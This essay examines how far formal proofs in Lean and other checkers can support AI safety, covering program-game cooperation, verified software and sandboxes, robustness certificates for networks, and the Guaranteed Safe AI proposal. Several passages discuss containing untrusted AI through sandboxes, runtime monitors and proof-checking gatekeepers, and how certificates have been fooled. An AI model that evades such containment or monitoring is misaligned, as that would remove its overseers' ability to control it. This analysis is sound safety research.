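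Software can reduce how much they have to read. *Lean Atlas* (2026) describes Lean Compass, a tool that lists the definitions in a project that can change what a chosen theorem means and leaves out those that matter only to the proof.

Volunteers should then test the definitions on simple cases. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot, as it should, defects against a program that always defects and, with a large enough k, cooperates with one that always cooperates. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* applies the same idea to an assumption behind its main theorem, that an outside service truthfully reports what each player intends to do. The project isolates this assumption in one place and shows that it is neither impossible nor trivial by giving one example that satisfies it and another that doesn't.

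For the proofs, the project could copy FormalSLT, which accepts AI-written changes only after they pass automatic checks. *CausalSmith* (2026), which describes a Lean library about cause and effect, adds a human step. People choose the results and set the main definitions, AI agents draft the statements and proofs, and a person then checks that each formal statement matches the intended claim.

The project should also publish a list of what it hasn't formalised. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), whose theory Lean has only partly checked, lists four standard facts that still need formal proofs. Without such a list, readers may assume that Lean has checked the whole theory.

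### Are the definitions the real problem?

A sceptic could object that safety theory has plenty of valid proofs and too few good definitions. Mathematics has no requirement that axioms describe anything real, as the essay *Agent foundations* points out, but a safety theorem is useful only if they do. A made-up example shows how little a formal proof can mean:

```
structure SafeAgent where
  risk : ℝ
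  risk_small : risk ≤ 0.01

theorem safe_agents_are_safe (a : SafeAgent) : a.risk ≤ 0.01 :=
  a.risk_small
```

Lean accepts this because a `SafeAgent` is defined as an agent with a small `risk`, but nothing connects that number to what any system does. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) has a similar problem. It formalises the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is reasonable, but then adds Lean definitions of alignment and of avoiding catastrophe and calls the result a significant advance for AI alignment. The theorem was already well established, and naming a Lean definition "alignment" doesn't make any system easier to align.

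Defenders of formalisation reply that it forces people to state their assumptions. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* is meant to do this. It accompanies a paper on "assumption accounting" for Robert Aumann's theorem that two people who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly disagree after learning different things.

The work on cooperation is a better test of this reply, because it changed what people knew about an assumption. The first step in the proof of Löb's theorem is that Peano arithmetic can check any proof. When proofs have a length limit, the length of this check matters. Earlier work by Andrew Critch and others assumed that it grows only in proportion to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a weaker bound, in which the check can grow as fast as the sixteenth power of the proof's length, and showed that this is enough for two DupocBots to cooperate. This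 step took 96,000 of the 159,000 lines. The earlier work had listed the assumption openly, but the theorem no longer depends on it.

Duclaux and colleagues also found a mistake in a published example about DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". Critch, Dennis and Russell had stated that DIMCID cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In fact, with a large enough search limit, DIMCID defects against every opponent, including one that never defects. If the sentence had a proof, DIMCID would defect, and the sentence would be true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it therefore has one.

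The DIMCID argument is only a few lines long, so a careful reader could have found it without Lean. It still shows that experts can be wrong about what follows from their own definitions, particularly when programs reason about themselves. The sceptic's objection is too strong on this point, although neither discovery makes it more likely that real AI systems behave like DupocBot.

Formal proofs can also help people improve a definition, because Lean shows which proofs fail when the definition changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate still works if the human judges are reliably wrong about some questions. Someone could change the existing Lean code to allow for such errors and see where the argument relies on the judges being right.

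## Could the safety of a real AI system be machine-checked?

Parts of a real AI system's safety could be machine-checked. A deployed AI system combines a trained neural network with ordinary software that runs the network, limits its access to other computers and passes on its output. In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs about widely used software in weeks. Proofs about trained networks cover much narrower properties, mostly of networks far smaller than a modern language model. A proof about a system's effects on the world depends on a mathematical model of the world, and researchers disagree about whether good enough models are possible.

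### The software around a model

A sandbox that keeps an AI agent off the internet is an ordinary program. If it has a bug, the agent may reach the internet no matter how carefully the developers trained the model. A proof about a sandbox would concern code that people run, unlike the theorems about idealised agents.

The best-known proof of this kind is about seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what other programs may access. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues finished a proof in Isabelle that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do exactly what a formal description says they should. The proof took about 20 person-years. Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme, reports that seL4 and similar components later withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

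Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a much faster project. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project. OSS-Fuzz runs programs on huge numbers of random or unusual inputs to see whether they crash, a technique called fuzzing.

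A fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to one part of the library. Claude proved for 239 entry points that this program runs safely on every input under 64 MB. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), this means that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Testing could never cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The work took a few weeks, and the proofs were checked by the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

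The guarantee covers only programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, that run as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a mathematical model of Linux. A web server that uses one of these libraries probably runs on a different processor with many threads. The proofs also don't show that a library does its job, since a decompression program that always returned an empty file would never crash either. The seL4 proof covered everything the kernel's C code does, so comparing 20 years with a few weeks exaggerates the speed-up. Claude also patched bugs in some libraries, including bugs that people had missed for years, and it could not prove some targets.

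Smith's headline puts the proofs at 180 million lines, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts them at a billion. The discrepancy matters little for trust, since readers only need to examine the formal statements and the models of the processor and operating system.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved stronger properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and definitions of how the processor works. A person guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Other agents then searched for proofs without help, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification.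 At a minute per line, a person could read the 26,000 lines in about 11 working weeks.

Both projects verified compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86, the type of processor in many desktop computers and servers. The proof covers everything a Linux process does while running one complete program. Leip notes that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

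A system can still have bugs in the parts that a proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzing found a memory error in Lean's runtime, which nobody had verified.

Another risk is that the proof is about a simplified copy of the program. In September 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had an AI model formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, which led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but point out that it doesn't prove the toolkit correct. A checked proof covers the model's formal version of the code, and someone still has to make sure that this version behaves like the original. Tolmach and Klaus are right, although they have an interest in saying so because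 they work for a company that sells verification.

### A privacy guarantee

Sometimes the property people care about already has a precise definition. Differential privacy, for example, limits how much a published statistic, or a model trained on personal data, can reveal about one person. A procedure is ε-differentially private if adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any set of outcomes by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 0.1, this factor is about 1.105, so a result with a 10% chance without that person's data has at most about an 11% chance with it.

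Programs achieve differential privacy by adding random noise, and a small mistake in how they generate the noise can break the guarantee. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) describes SampCert, a Lean library with more than 12,000 lines of proof. It includes verified programs that generate two standard kinds of noise, and Amazon Web Services uses these programs in its products. The developers needed results from Fourier analysis to prove that the noise was right, and they took these from mathlib.

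Someone has to choose ε by deciding how much privacy people should have, and SampCert's proof doesn't help with that decision. At ε = 20, the theorem would still be true, but the factor would be about 485 million and Alice would have almost no protection.

### Trained networks

Nobody can write a complete specification for "this is a picture of a cat", so researchers usually prove something weaker about image classifiers. A robustness certificate states that no change to a particular input within a given size limit will alter the network's answer.

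Take a tiny network that uses two sensor readings, x and y, to decide whether a machine may keep running. It computes:

- a = max(0, 2x − y)
- b = max(0, x + y − 10)
- score = a − b

The machine keeps running if the score is positive. When x is 8 and y is 4, a is 12, b is 2 and the score is 10. Now suppose that each reading may be wrong by up to 1. Interval arithmetic carries the whole range of possible values through the network:

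- x is between 7 and 9, and y is between 3 and 5.
- 2x − y is between 9 and 15, so a is too.
- x + y − 10 is between 0 and 4, so b is too.
- The score is therefore between 9 − 4 = 5 and 15 − 0 = 15.

The score is always positive, so the decision is certified for errors of up to 1. If the readings may be wrong by up to 3, the same method gives a range from −5 to 21 and can't certify the decision. But the real score never falls below 1. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest a, which requires x to be 5, with the largest b, which requires x to be 11. Lean can prove the stronger result, at least for whole-number readings:

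```
def score (x y : Int) : Int :=
  max 0 (2 * x - y) - max 0 (x + y - 10)

theorem robust (x y : Int)
    (hx : 5 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 11) (hy : 1 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 7) :
    0 < score x y := by
  unfold score
  omega
```

The tactic `omega` splits each `max` into two cases, zero or positive. Two `max` terms give at most four cases, but each additional term can double the number, so exact methods soon become too slow. Practical tools combine rough bounds with a limited number of case splits.

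In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 units like a and b. One property was that the network never advises that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. By 2023 the annual competition for verification tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The best tools could prove that some of its answers would stay the same under tightly limited changes to the image.

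A statistical method that works for larger networks adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote over the network's answers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that if one answer is far enough ahead, no small change to the image can alter the result. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) reached 71% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, for changes no larger overall than changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range. Since the votes come from a random sample, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

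None of this comes close to certifying a language model as safe. These certificates cover inputs close to one example, but a user can type anything. Researchers also have no agreed formal definition of an answer that helps someone build a weapon.

Even a valid certificate may not apply to the network as it runs. Verification tools often assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In 2020, Jia and Rinard used this difference to fool networks that a tool had certified. The code that runs a network on a graphics chip can also contain bugs. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists a project to formalise NVIDIA's low-level chip language in Lean so that people can prove this code correct.

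### Proving that a network performs well

One can also try to prove how often a network gives the right answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to output the largest number in a list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, so running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. With 20 numbers there would be about 10³⁶ lists, too many to run.

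A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. These networks pay most attention to the largest number and then copy it to the output. Bounding how much the smaller numbers can affect the output removes the need to try every combination of them. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. The shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and a more accurate understanding gave tighter bounds. The proofs consist of an argument on paper and a computation, so they don't have the guarantee that Lean's kernel would provide.

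The main obstacle was that each part of the networks deviated slightly from the simple procedure, in no obvious pattern. These deviations largely cancel out in practice, but a short proof has to allow for them all adding up. A larger network has many more parts, so the bound could easily become useless.

Later work has covered other small networks. In 2024, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found a way to bound a layer that earlier explanations had treated as a black box, in networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, studied networks that learn to combine elements of a finite group. Their method guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and took 30% of the time needed to try every input. These are proofs about trained networks, but the tasks have simple, exact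 answers, unlike most of what people ask a language model to do. Agrawal and Gross later worked with others on the proofs about the 123 libraries.

### "Guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed a way to prove things about what an AI system does to its surroundings. It has three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
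- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks a proof that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system controls the valve of a reservoir that is 100 cm deep. Rain adds at most 3 cm an hour, and opening the valve for an hour removes 5 cm. The system opens it whenever the level is 90 cm or more:

```
def release (level : Nat) : Nat :=
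  if level < 90 then 0 else 5

def levelAfter (level rain : Nat) : Nat :=
  level + rain - release level

theorem stays_low (level rain : Nat)
    (h : level ≤ 92) (hr : rain ≤ 3) :
    levelAfter level rain ≤ 92 := by
  unfold levelAfter release
  split <;> omega
```

`release` is the system's behaviour. The world model consists of `levelAfter` and the assumption `hr` about rain, and the specification is that the level stays at or below 92 cm. The theorem covers one hour, but each hour ends with the level at or below 92 cm, so the theorem also applies to the next. If the model is accurate, the reservoir therefore never overflows.

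The limit of 92 cm in this example is easy to find, but a suitable condition for a neural network that controls a power grid might be far too complicated to write by hand. Ammann suggests training another network to find one. Checking the condition would still be much easier than finding it, so people would need to trust only a small checker, as they do in Lean.

### Objections and replies

The reservoir could overflow despite the theorem. It might rain 4 cm in an hour, leaves might block the valve, or a faulty sensor might report 80 cm when the level is 98. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that such problems are much worse outside toy examples. He writes that the symbolic rules we have for physics, chemistry and biology are far from complete, and that even with complete rules it would be very hard to get accurate enough data about the starting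 conditions.

Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's authors, replied in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the fundamental laws governing everyday physics are completely known, and that engineers already have formal models and design rules for their fields. He also thought people should design systems so that their safety can be proved, instead of trying to prove things about arbitrary systems.

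Omohundro's point about fundamental laws gives his argument little support. Another participant in the discussion observed that nobody could work out the details of how water freezes from quantum theory alone. Scientists use measurements to choose approximations, and engineers add safety margins for whatever the approximations leave out. Omohundro's point about design is stronger, because the reservoir's owner can add a second valve and a larger margin so that the proof depends less on the weather forecast.

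Designing the system well doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to specify. The theorem is still true if the released water floods a village downstream. A commenter on Dickson's post pointed out that one can prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but it is much harder to state, let alone prove, that the program will never send an innocent-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database. Everything in that example is software, which at least behaves predictably.

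Biology is harder still. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said one such proposal would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

People may disagree about how to specify social harms. A rule that an AI system must not manipulate voters needs a definition of manipulation, and a campaign manager and an election regulator would probably write different ones. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that safety methods based on specifying correct behaviour face theoretical as well as practical limits. Young shows that even a simplified version of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning is NP-complete, so there is no known method that solves every case quickly.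 This alone doesn't rule out the 2024 proposal, because designers can choose cases that are easy to verify, but that doesn't settle what counts as manipulation.

Ammann, another author of the 2024 proposal, accepts some of these difficulties. A specification could set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, which is less demanding than ruling out harm. The world model could include uncertainty about its own assumptions. While the system runs, a monitor could compare what happens with what the model allows, and a simpler backup system could take over if the two differ. In the reservoir example, 4 cm of rain would trigger the monitor, which might open an emergency outlet. The monitor would detect the flooding in the village only if somebody had arranged to measure the water there.

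When a commenter asked whether Omohundro hoped to prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he said he had a narrower aim, which was to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI. An untrusted AI system could submit a design with a proof that it meets the specification, and a trusted system would check the proof before anyone used the design. Mathlib can similarly accept a proof from a stranger because Lean checks it. Omohundro conceded that an AI system hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

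In his first response to Dickson, Omohundro passed on a prediction that AI would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. That has happened, but no one can find out how much it will rain by using a better prover.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme, directed by Dalrymple, to develop the 2024 proposal. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the funding as £59 million. The original aim was to show that AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. The organisers hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the proofs.

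The programme has since shifted its focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In late 2025 it cancelled a strand on training specialised AI models. The director said in an interview published by ARIA (2025) that ordinary frontier models would probably soon have many of the required abilities anyway. According to Ammann, who took over as director, £18 million moved from this work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Her May 2026 plan also drops the aim of building agreement on gatekeepers, because she thinks timely international consensus has become less likely.

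ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Their subjects range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA still hopes the programme will reach energy grids, transport and medical devices before it ends in late 2027.

Ammann attributes the change of plan to faster AI progress and to politics, so that change doesn't show that the original idea was mathematically impossible. But even the programme's director has turned first to software, where the model of the world can be a description of a processor.

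### What strangers could contribute

The Rust programming language already has a project of this kind. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest to verify Rust's standard library, which nearly every Rust program uses. Independent contributors work alongside academics and Amazon engineers, and servers automatically rerun thousands of proofs. A similar project could verify a sandbox for AI agents, or extend the other kinds of proof:

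| Subject of the proof | What a stranger could submit | What experts would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Software | A proof that the code meets an approved specification, or an input that breaks it | Whether the specification is strong enough, and whether the processor and operating system match their models |
| A trained network | A tighter bound on its errors, or an input that violates a claimed property | Which inputs and properties matter, and whether the proof allows for rounding |
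| Effects on the world | A controller with a proof that it is safe under a given world model | Whether the model leaves out anything important, and how much risk is acceptable |

The division of labour is clearest in software. Experts can sometimes write one rule that generates many specifications. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project that translates Rocq code into Lean. People define once what counts as a correct translation, and machines can then produce and check any number of translations.

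A stranger could submit a certificate for a network without explaining how they found it, because checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding one. Gross and colleagues' results suggest that strangers could also contribute explanations of how a network works, and the organisers could judge each explanation by how tight a bound on accuracy it gives. People would still have to decide whether accuracy on the chosen task is relevant to safety.

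When safety depends on a system's effects on the world, contributors might be most useful without writing any proofs. A local resident with records of heavier rain could show that the reservoir's model is wrong, and a villager downstream could point out what the specification omits. Lean can't check either contribution, so an engineer would have to look at the records and decide what to change.

In all three cases, somebody also has to confirm that the proof describes the system in use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which describes how developers can argue that a system is safe, treats this match between proof and system as part of the quality of a formal proof. For software, one can compare the installed copy with the verified program byte for byte, as Sutherland did with mathlib, but a reservoir has to be inspected, and reinspected after each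 storm.
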